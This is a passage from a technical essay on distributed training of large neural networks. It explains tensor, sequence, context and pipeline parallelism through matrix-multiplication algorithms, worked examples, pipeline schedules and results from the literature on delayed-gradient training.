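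By these calculations, the running example fits easily on an 80-gigabyte GPU, since stage 3 needs about 3.6 gigabytes at its peak and the activations need 12.9. Training can still run out of memory, however, because recomputation mixes short-lived arrays with long-lived ones and leaves gaps between them. In extreme cases, Rajbhandari and colleagues ran out of memory with over 30% of it still free, because no single gap was large enough for the next array. They solved this by reserving contiguous blocks for the long-lived arrays in advance. This fix is routine for a systems programmer, but the problem appears only when a large model runs.

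## Tensor parallelism as distributed matrix multiplication

Data parallelism can't use more GPUs than there are sequences in the batch, even if the GPUs split the training state among themselves. With a batch of 16 sequences, 48 of the 64 GPUs in the running example would sit idle. Tensor parallelism divides the individual matrix operations, so several GPUs can work on the same sequence. Most of the arithmetic in a transformer is multiplying large matrices, which parallel programmers have known how to do since the 1960s, so they would presumably have little to learn here.

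### Multiplying matrices on a grid

Cannon's algorithm, from Lynn Cannon's 1969 doctoral thesis, multiplies two square matrices, A and B, on p processors arranged in a square grid. Each processor holds one block of A, one of B and one of the product C = AB. An initial shift gives each processor a pair of blocks whose product contributes to its block of C. Each processor then multiplies its pair, adds the result to its block of C, and passes the block of A to a neighbour in the same row and the block of B to a neighbour in the same column. After √p rounds, C is complete.

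In place of the shifts, van de Geijn and Watts (1997), in *SUMMA*, used broadcasts. Take a 2 × 2 grid on which processor (0, 1) has to compute

C₀₁ = A₀₀B₀₁ + A₀₁B₁₁

but owns only A₀₁ and B₀₁. In round 1, the processors in the first column broadcast their blocks of A along their rows, and those in the first row broadcast their blocks of B down their columns. Processor (0, 1) thus receives A₀₀ and can compute the first term. In round 2, the second column and the second row broadcast, and B₁₁ arrives for the second term. A larger grid works the same way, with √p rounds. Each processor receives roughly 2n²/√p numbers in total and never needs a whole matrix.

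SUMMA is easier to explain and program than Cannon's algorithm, yet specialists took a quarter of a century longer to find it. In their paper on SUMMA, van de Geijn and Watts found it strange to be writing about parallel matrix multiplication almost two decades after the first commercial parallel machines. Netlib's *PBLAS*, a page of example programs, credits a 1994 paper by Agarwal, Gustavson and Zubair with first suggesting the method.

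Both algorithms store one copy of each matrix. Solomonik and Demmel (2011), in *Communication-Optimal Parallel 2.5D Matrix Multiplication and LU Factorization Algorithms*, used spare memory to reduce communication. Their 2.5D algorithm arranges the processors in c layers, each with its own copy of A and B. Each layer does a share of Cannon's rounds, and the processors then add up the layers' results. Each processor sends about n²/√(cp) numbers instead of n²/√p, which matches the theoretical minimum for that amount of memory, apart from constant factors. With 64 processors, using four copies halves the traffic and arranges the processors in a 4 × 4 × 4 cube, the three-dimensional extreme of the method. Agarwal and colleagues (1995) had already described a three-dimensional algorithm.

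Spare memory helps most when many processors share a small problem. On 16,384 nodes of a Blue Gene/P supercomputer, Solomonik and Demmel multiplied matrices of size 8,192 at 2.6 times the speed of Cannon's algorithm. With matrices of size 65,536 on 2,048 nodes, the speedup was only 1.2.

### Two multiplications with one sum

The part of a transformer layer that processes tokens separately is called the feed-forward block. It computes

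Z = f(XW₁)W₂

where X has one row per token and f is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. In the running example, W₁ widens each token's vector from 4,096 to 16,384 numbers and W₂ narrows it again.

*Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary et al., 2019) considers two ways to divide W₁. Splitting W₁ by rows, and X by columns, gives each GPU a partial sum of every entry of XW₁. The GPUs must add these up before applying f, because f of a sum is generally not the sum of the f's. Splitting W₁ by columns gives each GPU some finished entries, so it can apply f to them immediately. W₂ is then split by rows, so that each GPU holds the rows that multiply its entries. The GPUs communicate only once, to add up their contributions to Z.

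Two GPUs and one token are enough to check this. Let f replace negative numbers by zero, and let

X = (1, 2), W₁ = [3 1; −1 1], W₂ = [2 1; 1 −1]

with semicolons between the rows. The serial program computes XW₁ = (1, 3), which f leaves unchanged, and then Z = (5, −2). If the GPUs split W₁ by rows, their partial sums are (3, 1) and (−2, 2). Applying f before adding gives (3, 3) instead of (1, 3), which is wrong. The table follows the column-then-row split, including a backward pass that starts from a gradient of (1, 2) with respect to Z.

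| Quantity | GPU 0 | GPU 1 | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input X | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | None |
| Column of W₁ | (3, −1) | (1, 1) | None |
| Entry of f(XW₁) | 1 | 3 | None |
| Row of W₂ | (2, 1) | (1, −1) | None |
| Contribution to Z | (2, 1) | (3, −3) | All-reduce gives (5, −2) |
| Gradient with respect to Z | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | None |
| Gradient for the row of W₂ | (1, 2) | (3, 6) | None |
| Gradient with respect to the entry | 4 | −1 | None |
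| Gradient for the column of W₁ | (4, 8) | (−1, −2) | None |
| Contribution to the gradient with respect to X | (12, −4) | (−1, −1) | All-reduce gives (11, −5) |

The GPUs perform an all-reduce at the exit of the block in the forward pass and at the entrance in the backward pass. Shoeybi and colleagues implement this with a pair of operators, each of which is the identity in one direction and an all-reduce in the other. Both GPUs use the same X, so X influences the loss through both, and the backward all-reduce sums the two contributions to its gradient, as in adjoint methods.

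Adjoint methods can also lead to a mistake at the exit. An all-reduce adds several inputs and gives each GPU a copy of the result. If one treats these copies as separate variables, the adjoint of the all-reduce is another all-reduce. But both GPUs compute the same loss from the same Z, so each already has the complete gradient (1, 2). A second all-reduce would turn this into (2, 4) and double every gradient in the block. The programmer can avoid the error by checking whether the GPUs hold shares of a gradient or copies of it, and comparing the gradients with the serial program's would reveal it immediately.

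Each GPU can update its own parts of the matrices without exchanging parameters. With 8 GPUs, each therefore holds about 19 of the 155 gigabytes of training state in the running example, even without sharded data parallelism.

### Attention and the vocabulary

Attention, the other part of the layer, lets tokens influence one another. Three matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The network compares each token's query with the other tokens' keys and uses the resulting scores to take a weighted average of their values. It does this separately in several heads, each working on its own slice of the three vectors. A fourth matrix then combines the heads' results.

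The heads don't interact before that last multiplication, so Shoeybi and colleagues gave each GPU complete heads. They split the query, key and value matrices by columns, along the boundaries between heads, and the fourth matrix by rows. If the running example has 32 heads of 128 numbers, each of the 8 GPUs processes four heads. Attention then needs one all-reduce in the forward pass and one in the backward pass, like the feed-forward block.

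The last multiplication of the network needs separate treatment. It gives every token in the vocabulary a score for being the next one, and GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries. Shoeybi and colleagues padded it to 51,200 so that each of 8 GPUs got an equal share of a convenient size. With the same vocabulary, the scores for 4,096 tokens would take up about 419 megabytes in 16 bits, so gathering them all would be wasteful. The loss for a token is

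log(Σᵢ exp(xᵢ)) − x_t

where the xᵢ are the scores and x_t is the score of the correct next token. Each GPU can therefore sum the exponentials of its own scores and exchange only that sum. One 32-bit number per token comes to 16 kilobytes. A careful programmer would also subtract the largest score first so the exponentials don't overflow, which takes another small exchange. All this is routine for a numerical analyst who can see the formula in the serial program.

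### Why tensor parallelism stays within a machine

With one sequence of 4,096 tokens, each all-reduce sums arrays of 4,096 × 4,096 two-byte numbers, or 33.6 megabytes each. Each layer needs two all-reduces in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, so the 48 layers need 192 per training step, with a total payload of 6.4 gigabytes. Recomputing the activations repeats the forward pass and its communication, which raises the totals to 288 all-reduces and 9.7 gigabytes.

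In a ring of 8 GPUs, each GPU sends 1.75 times the payload, or 11.3 gigabytes per sequence without recomputation. Data parallelism requires 38 gigabytes for the gradients, but the GPUs exchange them only once per step, however many sequences they process, and can do so while the backward pass is still running. With tensor parallelism, the next operation usually can't start until the sum has arrived.

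At 400 trillion operations per second each, the 8 GPUs need about 0.075 seconds to compute a training step for the sequence. Shoeybi and colleagues give a bandwidth of 300 gigabytes per second between GPUs in the same server. At that rate, communication adds 0.04 seconds, for a total of 0.11 seconds. At 50 gigabytes per second, the figure used for links between machines, communication would add 0.23 seconds, three times as long as the computation.

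Using 16 GPUs on two machines would halve the computing time to 0.037 seconds, but each GPU would have to send 12.1 gigabytes. In a simple ring, the slow links between the machines would limit the speed, so communication would take 0.24 seconds and the total time would be about two and a half times as long as with eight GPUs. Running several rings over several network adapters can narrow the gap but doesn't usually close it. On Shoeybi and colleagues' cluster, 8 adapters gave each server 100 gigabytes per second for all its traffic to other servers.

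Even within a server, each added GPU speeds up training by less. Shoeybi and colleagues trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on a fixed batch of 8 sequences and found that 2 GPUs were 1.64 times as fast as one, 4 GPUs 2.34 times and 8 GPUs 2.98 times. They attribute this to each GPU doing less computation, so that the overheads of communication and memory access dominate. Finding the point where another GPU stops being worthwhile requires measurement.

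### Is it just matrix multiplication?

Every step of the Megatron-LM scheme uses elementary block algebra, but someone who knew only the numerical literature might well not choose it. The scheme divides each matrix in one direction only, and each GPU needs all of X. Van de Geijn and Watts treat such layouts as a special case of SUMMA in which the grid has a single row or column. For large square matrices, a grid with multiple rows and columns moves less data.

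The one-dimensional layout works well here because splitting W₁ by columns and W₂ by rows lets each GPU keep its part of the widened array between the two multiplications. With 8 GPUs, each sends 59 megabytes. Splitting both matrices by columns, as if the two products were separate problems, would require gathering the 134-megabyte widened array before the second product and the 34-megabyte result after it, so each GPU would send 147 megabytes.

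This saving depends on the structure of the network. A function that mixed the numbers in a row, such as a normalisation, would need an extra exchange if it came between W₁ and W₂. Without heads, splitting attention would require more communication. In the porting version of the question, the parallel programmer can read these properties off the serial program, and searching for matrix products that can share a communication step is an ordinary optimisation. In the from-scratch version, the programmer does not yet have a network to read them from.

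A more direct transfer from numerical computing is to run SUMMA on every product. *An Efficient 2D Method for Training Super-Large Deep Learning Models* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2021) does this in a system called Optimus, which splits both parameters and activations into blocks across a square grid of GPUs. Each product has the same layout as its factors, so the next multiplication can begin without rearranging the data. The backward pass can also use SUMMA. For C = AB, the gradients with respect to A and B are GBᵀ and AᵀG, where G is the gradient with respect to C, and SUMMA has variants for products with a transposed factor. Van de Geijn and Watts published MPI code for these variants in the 1990s.

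Attention is harder to distribute in this way. Xu and colleagues first considered dividing the queries and keys by tokens and width, as in SUMMA. This would also spread the attention scores over the grid, with one score for every pair of tokens in every head. In the running example, with 32 heads, there are 32 times as many scores as entries of X. Xu and colleagues instead gave each GPU complete sequences and complete heads, so that it could compute attention locally. Even the layout closest to the textbook therefore required some knowledge of the network.

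Their cost formulas show when each layout needs less communication. For b sequences of s tokens, a network of width h and p GPUs, each GPU transfers the following amounts in the forward pass of one layer:

Megatron-LM: 4·((p−1)/p)·bsh

Optimus: (log₂(p)/(2√p))·(7bsh + 12h²)

The 12h² term appears because SUMMA broadcasts blocks of the parameters as well as the activations. The table gives the values of the formulas for the running example, with two bytes per number.

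| GPUs in the group | Megatron-LM, 1 sequence | Optimus, 1 sequence | Megatron-LM, 32 sequences | Optimus, 32 sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 101 MB | 319 MB | 3.2 GB | 4.0 GB |
| 16 | 126 MB | 319 MB | 4.0 GB | 4.0 GB |
| 64 | 132 MB | 239 MB | 4.2 GB | 3.0 GB |

The one-dimensional layout works better for small groups or small batches, and the grid works better for large groups with large batches. Xu and colleagues measured a similar pattern when they increased model size along with the number of GPUs. Megatron-LM was 16% faster than Optimus on 4 GPUs, the two were nearly equal on 16, and Optimus was 1.48 times as fast on 64. Optimus could also fit a batch 8 times as large on 64 GPUs, because Megatron-LM keeps a full copy of many activations on every GPU.

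The comparison on 64 GPUs is somewhat biased toward Optimus. Each machine had only 4 GPUs, so Megatron-LM's all-reduces ran across 16 machines, a poor arrangement for its communication traffic. A practical baseline would have used tensor parallelism within each machine and another method between machines.

*Maximizing Parallelism in Distributed Training for Huge Neural Networks* (2021) went beyond two dimensions by adapting a three-dimensional algorithm to training. Singh, Singhania and colleagues also used a three-dimensional algorithm in AxoNN, a training system built by supercomputing specialists and described in *Democratizing AI* (2025). They warn that SUMMA and Cannon's algorithm cause serious communication bottlenecks for models with hundreds of billions of parameters on hundreds of GPUs. They started from Agarwal's algorithm on a grid with axes x, y and z, and saved memory by dividing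 the parameters along z instead of copying them. The GPUs therefore have to gather the parameters along z before each multiplication, and an all-reduce along y then completes the product. In the backward pass, the GPUs sum the input's gradient along x and use a reduce-scatter along z for the parameters' gradients.

The product has a different layout from the input, so the next multiplication can't use it directly. Singh and colleagues solved this by swapping the roles of x and y in every other layer of parameters. If the grid extends only along x, this reduces to Megatron-LM's scheme, which splits one matrix by columns and the next by rows. If it extends only along z, the result is sharded data parallelism. One can therefore get from the numerical literature to the column-then-row pairing by asking how to chain two products without rearranging the data between them. But Singh and colleagues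 already knew Megatron-LM and sharded data parallelism, so their derivation is better evidence that this path exists than that a newcomer would take it.

The extra dimensions can speed up training on large machines. *A 4D Hybrid Algorithm to Scale Parallel Training to Thousands of GPUs* (2023), an earlier paper on AxoNN, reports that the system was 25–45% faster than Megatron-LM on the Perlmutter supercomputer, with models from 5 to 80 billion parameters on 64 to 1,024 GPUs. It beat fully sharded data parallelism by 10–18% on the 10-, 20- and 40-billion-parameter models, and by 55% on 1,024 GPUs. The layout may not explain the whole speedup, since Singh and colleagues also credit AxoNN's performance to tuned matrix routines and to overlapping communication with computation.

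### Splitting the sequence

In Megatron-LM, every GPU performs the same normalisation, dropout and additions on the same complete array between the two blocks of a layer. Shoeybi and colleagues chose this because repeating the work is faster than sending the results, but as a result every GPU stores the same activations.

The method that divides the optimizer state in sharded data parallelism also works here. The GPUs replace the all-reduce after a block with its first half, a reduce-scatter, which leaves each of 8 GPUs with the finished vectors for 512 of the 4,096 tokens. Each GPU normalises only those, and an all-gather restores the complete array before the next block. This technique, called sequence parallelism, leaves the traffic unchanged but reduces the storage for such an array from 33.6 megabytes to 4.2 on each GPU.

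Besta and colleagues list context parallelism as a separate method. It keeps the sequence divided among the GPUs throughout the network, which is useful for very long sequences. Only attention needs data from other GPUs, namely the keys and values of their tokens. The GPUs can pass these around a ring, much as processors pass blocks in Cannon's algorithm. The weighted average of the values is a quotient of two sums over tokens, so each GPU can add to both sums as the pieces arrive and divide at the end. In the running example, each GPU sends 8.4 megabytes seven times, or 59 megabytes per layer in the forward pass, half as much as with tensor parallelism. Context parallelism doesn't divide the parameters, so it doesn't replace the other methods.

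An even split of the tokens would give some GPUs much more work than others. In a language model, tokens usually attend only to earlier tokens, so the GPU with the last eighth of the sequence computes about 15 times as many scores as the GPU with the first eighth. The remedy, familiar to programmers who have factorised triangular matrices, is to give each GPU one piece from near the beginning of the sequence and another from near the end.

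### Typical errors

Most mistakes in tensor parallelism concern which numbers are split across GPUs and which are copied to each one. If the second matrix product has a bias, a constant vector added to the result, and each GPU adds it before the all-reduce, the result includes the bias 8 times. The norm of the gradient also requires a sum across GPUs, and that sum must count the duplicated normalisation parameters only once. Some programs store the query, key and value matrices side by side in one matrix, and cutting it into 8 equal pieces gives the first GPU only queries. Comparing the parallel program's results with the serial program's on a small network reveals all three mistakes.

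Dropout is harder to check. GPUs that hold the same activations have to set the same ones to zero, or their copies will differ and the next all-reduce will sum results computed from different inputs. Inside attention, each GPU has different heads and should draw different random numbers. Shoeybi and colleagues therefore use two random number generators on each GPU, one with a common seed and one with a seed unique to that GPU. If the program recomputes activations during the backward pass, it has to restore the states of both generators first.

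If all the GPUs use the same random seed for all dropout, attention heads on different GPUs drop activations in the same pattern. This error doesn't crash the program, and the loss probably looks normal. Comparing gradients with the serial program doesn't help much either, because the two programs draw different random numbers. The obvious way to make their results comparable is to switch dropout off, which also hides the error.

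## Pipeline parallelism as a scheduling problem

Tensor parallelism exchanges too much data to work well between machines. Pipeline parallelism cuts the network between layers instead. In the running example, suppose that 8 GPUs, one in each machine, each hold a group of 6 consecutive layers, called a stage. Each GPU sends the next one only the output of its last layer, which is 33.6 megabytes for a sequence of 4,096 tokens, and later receives a gradient of the same size. A GPU in the middle of the pipeline therefore sends 67 megabytes per sequence, compared with 11.3 gigabytes for tensor parallelism on 8 GPUs. At 50 gigabytes per second, one transfer takes 0.7 milliseconds, while the forward pass through a stage takes about 25 milliseconds. Communication takes little time by comparison, and the hard part is keeping all the GPUs busy.

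### From dependencies to a schedule

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *GPipe*, described the dependencies for a pipelining library they built at Google. Cut the batch into m microbatches, and write F(k, j) for the forward pass of microbatch j through stage k and B(k, j) for its backward pass. Then:

- F(k, j) needs the output of F(k−1, j).
- B(k, j) needs the activations from F(k, j) and the gradient from B(k+1, j).
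- The update of stage k needs B(k, j) for every microbatch j.

All three follow from the equations for a training step, so in the porting version the parallel programmer can work them out from the serial program. Splitting the batch is harmless, as it is in data parallelism, because the gradient is a sum over examples. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, splits a small network between two devices and passes the gradient back across the boundary by hand. The results match the unsplit network's with no rounding difference.

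If the batch went through in one piece, only one GPU would have work at any moment. Splitting it into microbatches lets GPU 1 start on the second microbatch while GPU 2 works on the first. The table shows GPipe's schedule, which is the simplest, for 3 GPUs and 4 microbatches. F2 is the forward pass of microbatch 2 and B2 is its backward pass, and each takes one time slot.

| Slot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
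|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU 1 | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | – | – | – | – | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
| GPU 2 | – | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | – | – | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 | – |
| GPU 3 | – | – | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 | – | – |

Each GPU is idle for 4 of the 12 slots. In general, the last of p GPUs can't start until the first microbatch has passed through p−1 stages, and the first GPU can't finish until the last gradient has come back through them. If the forward and backward passes of one microbatch through one stage take a time t together, each GPU works for mt and the step lasts (m+p−1)t. The idle share is

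(p−1)/(m+p−1)

With 4 stages, the idle share of the total time is 3/19, or about 16%, for 16 microbatches and 3/67, or 4.5%, for 64. How the time t is split between the two passes doesn't affect this share. Narayanan and colleagues divide the idle time by the working time instead of the total, which gives (p−1)/m, or 19% and 4.7% for the same two cases. Anyone comparing published figures has to check which definition each one uses.

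Measurements only partly agree with the formula. The baseline is two accelerators that process a batch in one piece, and so do the work of one. For 8 accelerators with 32 microbatches, the formula predicts a speedup of 6.6, and Huang and colleagues measured 6.3 for a transformer. With 4 microbatches it predicts 2.9, but they measured 4.8. They adjusted the batch size where memory required it, which may also have affected the speedups. Their accelerators could also start recomputing activations before the gradient arrived, which the formula doesn't account for.

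### Particle sweeps

Nuclear engineers already had the forward half of this schedule. Their transport simulations calculate how many particles cross each cell of a grid in each direction. For each direction, a cell needs results from its upstream neighbours, so the computation sweeps across the grid from one corner. The usual parallel method comes from a 1992 paper by Koch, Baker and Alcouffe, listed among the references in *Parallel Sweeps*, the documentation of the transport code OpenSn. Each process owns a column of cells and starts on the next direction as soon as it finishes the current one.

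Adams, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Optimal Parallel Transport Sweeps on Semi-Structured Grids*, work through a case with four processes and 8 tasks per process and direction. A single direction takes 11 rounds, of which each process works for 8. With n directions in a row, the efficiency is

8n/(3 + 8n)

With two directions, the processes are busy 16/19 of the time and idle about 16% of it, the same as with 4 stages and 16 microbatches. *Performance Analysis of Multidimensional Wavefront Algorithms with Application to Deterministic Particle Transport* (Hoisie, Lubeck and Wasserman, 1999) counts the computing steps as the length of the pipeline plus the number of sweeps minus one, which is m+p−1 if p is the length and m is the number of sweeps.

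The choice of task size also carries over. Smaller tasks fill the pipeline sooner, but communication takes up a larger share of each task's time. Adams and colleagues included both effects in one performance model and let a program choose the sizes. Narayanan and colleagues found that the best microbatch size depends on the problem and can raise throughput by 15%.

In a sweep, a transport code can pass on its boundary values and move to the next task, but in training every microbatch comes back through the same GPUs in reverse order, and each GPU has to keep the microbatch's activations until it returns. A GPU in the middle of a step may therefore have both a forward and a backward pass ready to run, and which it runs first affects how much memory it needs.

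### One forward, one backward

In the GPipe schedule, every GPU stores activations for all m microbatches before it starts its first backward pass. Without recomputation, the activations for 6 layers of the running example take about 2.4 gigabytes per microbatch of one 4,096-token sequence, or 77 gigabytes per GPU for 32 microbatches. The training state for the 6 layers adds another 19 gigabytes, bringing the total to about 96, which exceeds the memory of an 80-gigabyte GPU.

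In *PipeDream*, Harlap, Narayanan and colleagues (2018) had each GPU alternate between forward and backward passes once the pipeline was full, an order they called one-forward-one-backward, or 1F1B. They rejected two simple rules because always putting forward passes first delays the updates, and always putting backward passes first sometimes leaves a GPU without work. The table applies 1F1B to the same small case, with a single update at the end, as in later work by Narayanan and colleagues.

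| Slot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU 1 | F1 | F2 | F3 | – | – | B1 | F4 | B2 | – | B3 | – | B4 |
| GPU 2 | – | F1 | F2 | – | B1 | F3 | B2 | F4 | B3 | – | B4 | – |
| GPU 3 | – | – | F1 | B1 | F2 | B2 | F3 | B3 | F4 | B4 | – | – |

With 1F1B, the step still takes 12 slots, and each GPU is still idle for 4. But GPU 1 never holds activations for more than 3 microbatches, GPU 2 for more than 2, or GPU 3 for more than 1. The first GPU runs p forward passes before its first backward pass. After that, each new forward pass follows a backward pass that has just freed the same amount of memory, so the GPU never holds activations for more than p microbatches, however large m is. In the running example, activations for 8 microbatches take up 19 gigabytes on the first GPU, and the total of 39 gigabytes fits easily. A parallel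 programmer who wrote down the dependencies and a memory limit would have a standard scheduling problem, and 1F1B is a solution to it.

### Shrinking the idle time

The running example, with 8 stages and 32 microbatches, is still idle 18% of the time. Interleaving reduces this by giving each GPU several smaller stages from different parts of the network. With two stages per GPU, the first GPU holds layers 1–3 and 25–27. Each microbatch goes around all 8 GPUs twice, but each stage takes half as long, so the pipeline fills and drains in half the time. Narayanan and colleagues show that using v stages per GPU divides the idle time by v but multiplies the communication by v. With v = 2, the idle share drops to 10%. They measured throughput gains of up to 10%. In the sweep literature, Adams and colleagues announced a later paper on a similar idea, in which processes own non-contiguous parts of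 the grid.

A bigger saving comes from splitting the backward pass into its two products per matrix. For a matrix W with input x and output z = Wx, *OptPipe* (2025) gives them in terms of the gradient ∇z:

∇x = Wᵀ∇z  and  ∇W = ∇z xᵀ

The previous stage is waiting for ∇x, but nothing needs ∇W until the update. In *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism*, Qi, Wan and colleagues (2024) therefore scheduled the two products separately and moved the weight gradients into idle slots. If each product takes one unit of time, a gradient travels back through 8 stages in 8 units instead of 16. Their schedules raised throughput by up to 23% over 1F1B with similar memory. According to *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024), one of these schedules has no idle time if there are at least 2p−1 microbatches, which is 15 for the running example. To eliminate idle time, Qi and colleagues also had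 to avoid synchronising the stages at the update. Capping the norm of the gradient, for instance, makes each stage wait for all the others.

The two products appear in every derivation of backpropagation, yet Qi and colleagues write that people had considered idle time in pipelines inevitable. Training frameworks usually run the whole backward pass with a single call, so it is easy to overlook that the pass has two separable parts. The parallel programmer has no such call and would have to write both products itself, so it might notice sooner than the experts did that they can be scheduled separately.

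Splitting uses more memory because the GPU must keep the inputs for the postponed products. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (2026) adds that the method conflicts with recomputation and needs prohibitive amounts of memory for large models.

Another way to occupy idle GPUs is to send microbatches in from both ends of the pipeline. *BSIPipe* (2026) describes an early version, Chimera, which runs two opposing pipelines on the same GPUs and so needs two copies of the parameters. *Distributed Hybrid Parallelism for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that DualPipe, the Chinese company DeepSeek's schedule for its model DeepSeek-V3, combines the two directions with the split backward pass. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of the many "expert" blocks in a layer. The University of Washington's *Introducing Piper*,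 which describes a programmable training system, cites DeepSeek's finding that sending tokens to their experts took about as long as the computation. DualPipe pairs the forward pass of one microbatch with the backward pass of another, so that one can compute while the other communicates.

A V-shaped variant stores each stage only once, which avoids the second copy of the parameters. With 4 GPUs and 8 stages, GPU 1 holds stages 1 and 8, GPU 2 holds 2 and 7, and so on. Microbatches travel down the line of GPUs and back up in the forward pass. Transport codes face a similar problem. Adams and colleagues start sweeps from all eight corners of the grid at once and resolve the resulting collisions with rules that provably minimize the number of rounds.

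*BSIPipe*, from October 2026, divides the work into units smaller than a microbatch. When sequences are very long, a batch contains few of them, so m is small and the idle share is large. The schedule therefore splits the sequences into pieces and runs the pieces in both directions. Since tokens usually attend only to earlier ones, the first piece can move to the next stage before the second has started.

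None of these schedules changes what the network computes, apart from rounding, so a programmer can derive them from the dependencies and test them against the serial program. In Piper, a schedule is a list of which pass runs where and in what order. A short Python function can generate the list, and the compiler inserts the messages. The dependencies alone don't determine which schedule is fastest. According to *A Tabular Schedule Abstraction for Communication-Aware Evaluation of Pipeline-Parallel LLM Training* (2026), a schedule with a lower idle share can still be slower if the GPUs can't overlap its communication with computation.

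### Hangs, slow stages and shared weights

With 1F1B, neighbouring GPUs send messages in both directions. GPU 1 may be sending activations to GPU 2 while GPU 2 is sending a gradient to GPU 1. If both sends wait until the other side is ready to receive, neither ever finishes. A single sweep can't deadlock like this because all its messages travel downstream, and the transport code that Hoisie and colleagues model simply receives, computes and sends. MPI programmers know the bug well and avoid it with non-blocking messages or a combined send-and-receive call. A test on a small neural network can still miss it because, as Hoisie and colleagues note, MPI implementations buffer messages differently depending on their size, so a small send may return immediately where a large one waits.

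Uneven stages waste time without causing any error, because the other stages have to wait for the slowest one. In the running example, a vocabulary of 50,257 entries makes the final matrix about as large as a whole layer. The last GPU then has 7 layers' worth of computation and the others have 6, so the others are idle a seventh of the time even when the pipeline is full. Moving a layer to another GPU doesn't help, because 49 units of work don't divide evenly by 8. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* reports that uneven stages and the gaps in the schedule together left 8 GPUs idle up to 30% of the time. Huang and colleagues saw the effect on 8 accelerators, where an image network with very uneven layers reached a speedup of 3.5 and the transformer reached 6.3.

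Where the layers differ, Harlap and colleagues timed each one over 1,000 small batches, then used dynamic programming to divide them into stages so that the slowest stage was as fast as possible. The algorithm is standard, but its inputs have to be measured.

Many language models, including GPT-2, use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the start and to score the vocabulary at the end. A pipeline puts these two uses on different GPUs, each of which computes only part of the matrix's gradient. The GPUs have to add the two parts before the update, or their copies of the matrix will differ. Comparing the gradients with those from the serial program exposes this error. The V-shaped layout avoids the problem because GPU 1 holds both ends of the network.

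Some errors depend on timing and may escape such a comparison. *Explicit State and Resource Contracts for Low-Precision Pipeline Parallel Training* (2026) describes a pipeline that replayed recorded sequences of GPU operations without making later operations wait for them, so other operations could access shared buffers too early. The parameters became wrong without raising an error, and the loss stayed finite. A CUDA expert knows this kind of bug but would have to suspect it before looking for it.

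### Outdated weights

All these schedules let the pipeline drain before each update, but the original PipeDream did not. Each stage updated its parameters, or weights, after every backward pass and went on to the next batch, so no GPU was idle once the pipeline was full. As a result, the weights can change while a batch is in the pipeline. With 4 stages, GPU 1 runs the forward pass of batch 5 after the update from batch 1. By the time the gradient for batch 5 returns, GPU 1 has also applied the updates from batches 2, 3 and 4.

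A backward pass with the newer weights would produce something that is not the gradient of the loss at any setting of the weights. Harlap and colleagues found that this naive version did not reach the accuracy of data-parallel training. They had each GPU keep the old weights for every batch in flight and use them again in the backward pass. With p stages and step size η, the update becomes

w⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = w⁽ᵗ⁾ − η∇f(w₁⁽ᵗ⁻ᵖ⁺¹⁾, w₂⁽ᵗ⁻ᵖ⁺²⁾, …, w_p⁽ᵗ⁾)

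where w₁ to w_p are the weights of the stages. The first stage's weights are p−1 updates old and the last stage's are current. The parallel programmer can derive all of this from the schedule. Whether training on such gradients works is a different kind of question.

For a quadratic loss with curvature a, plain gradient descent with step size η is stable if ηa < 2. If every gradient is one step old, the condition becomes ηa < 1, so a delay can make a run unstable at a step size that would be stable without it. This is only a partial guide, because the loss of a deep network isn't quadratic and language models are rarely trained with plain gradient descent.

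Zmushko, Petrov and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *One-Step Gradient Delay is Not a Barrier*, using a later version of PipeDream that updates once per batch, so every stage's gradient is exactly one update old. The table shows the loss on unseen text for a 360-million-parameter model. AdamW is a common variant of Adam, and Muon and Adan are newer update rules.

| Update rule | No delay | One-step delay | One-step delay, corrected |
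|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.612 | 2.890 | 2.640 |
| Muon | 2.578 | 2.590 | 2.583 |
| Adan | 2.641 | 2.651 | 2.653 |

The delay that badly damages training with AdamW hardly affects Muon or Adan. The clearest pattern was that delay does less harm to update rules that average gradients over more steps. Zmushko and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for this but no proof.

At each step, their correction compensates for the outdated update applied at the previous step. It worked for most rules but made Adan slightly worse, and when they applied a similar correction to the gradients instead of the updates, training diverged. They also tried an older correction based on a Taylor expansion, which a numerical analyst might think of first. It had no visible effect at most strengths and made the results worse at higher ones.

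Other experiments had produced mixed results. *Nesterov Method for Asynchronous Pipeline Parallel Optimization* (2025) reports that a model with a billion parameters did better with outdated weights than without them. But Zmushko and colleagues point out that the same method's loss was more than 0.2 worse at 16 stages, because its delay grows with the length of the pipeline. *Mitigating Staleness in Asynchronous Pipeline Parallelism via Basis Rotation* (2026) found that adding stages to a fixed model slowed convergence by a factor of 5.81. Theoretical work came late, and *Demystifying Pipeline Parallelism* (2026) describes itself as the first theoretical analysis of PipeDream.

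In their largest test, Zmushko and colleagues used Muon to train a mixture-of-experts model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. The final loss was 1.906 without delay, 1.911 with delay, and 1.906 with delay and correction. They leave open whether this result holds for runs of trillions of tokens.

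## Combining the layouts, and programs that find them by search

Tensor parallelism needs the fast links inside a machine, while pipeline and data parallelism can run over slower ones. Large runs therefore combine the three and assign each to links that can carry its traffic.

### A grid of 64 GPUs

A combined plan gives every GPU a position on a grid with one axis per method. For the running example, take 8-way tensor parallelism, 4 pipeline stages and 2 data-parallel copies, which use 8 × 4 × 2 = 64 GPUs. If r is the number of a GPU, counting from 0 and machine by machine, its coordinates are

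tensor = r mod 8, stage = ⌊r/8⌋ mod 4, copy = ⌊r/32⌋

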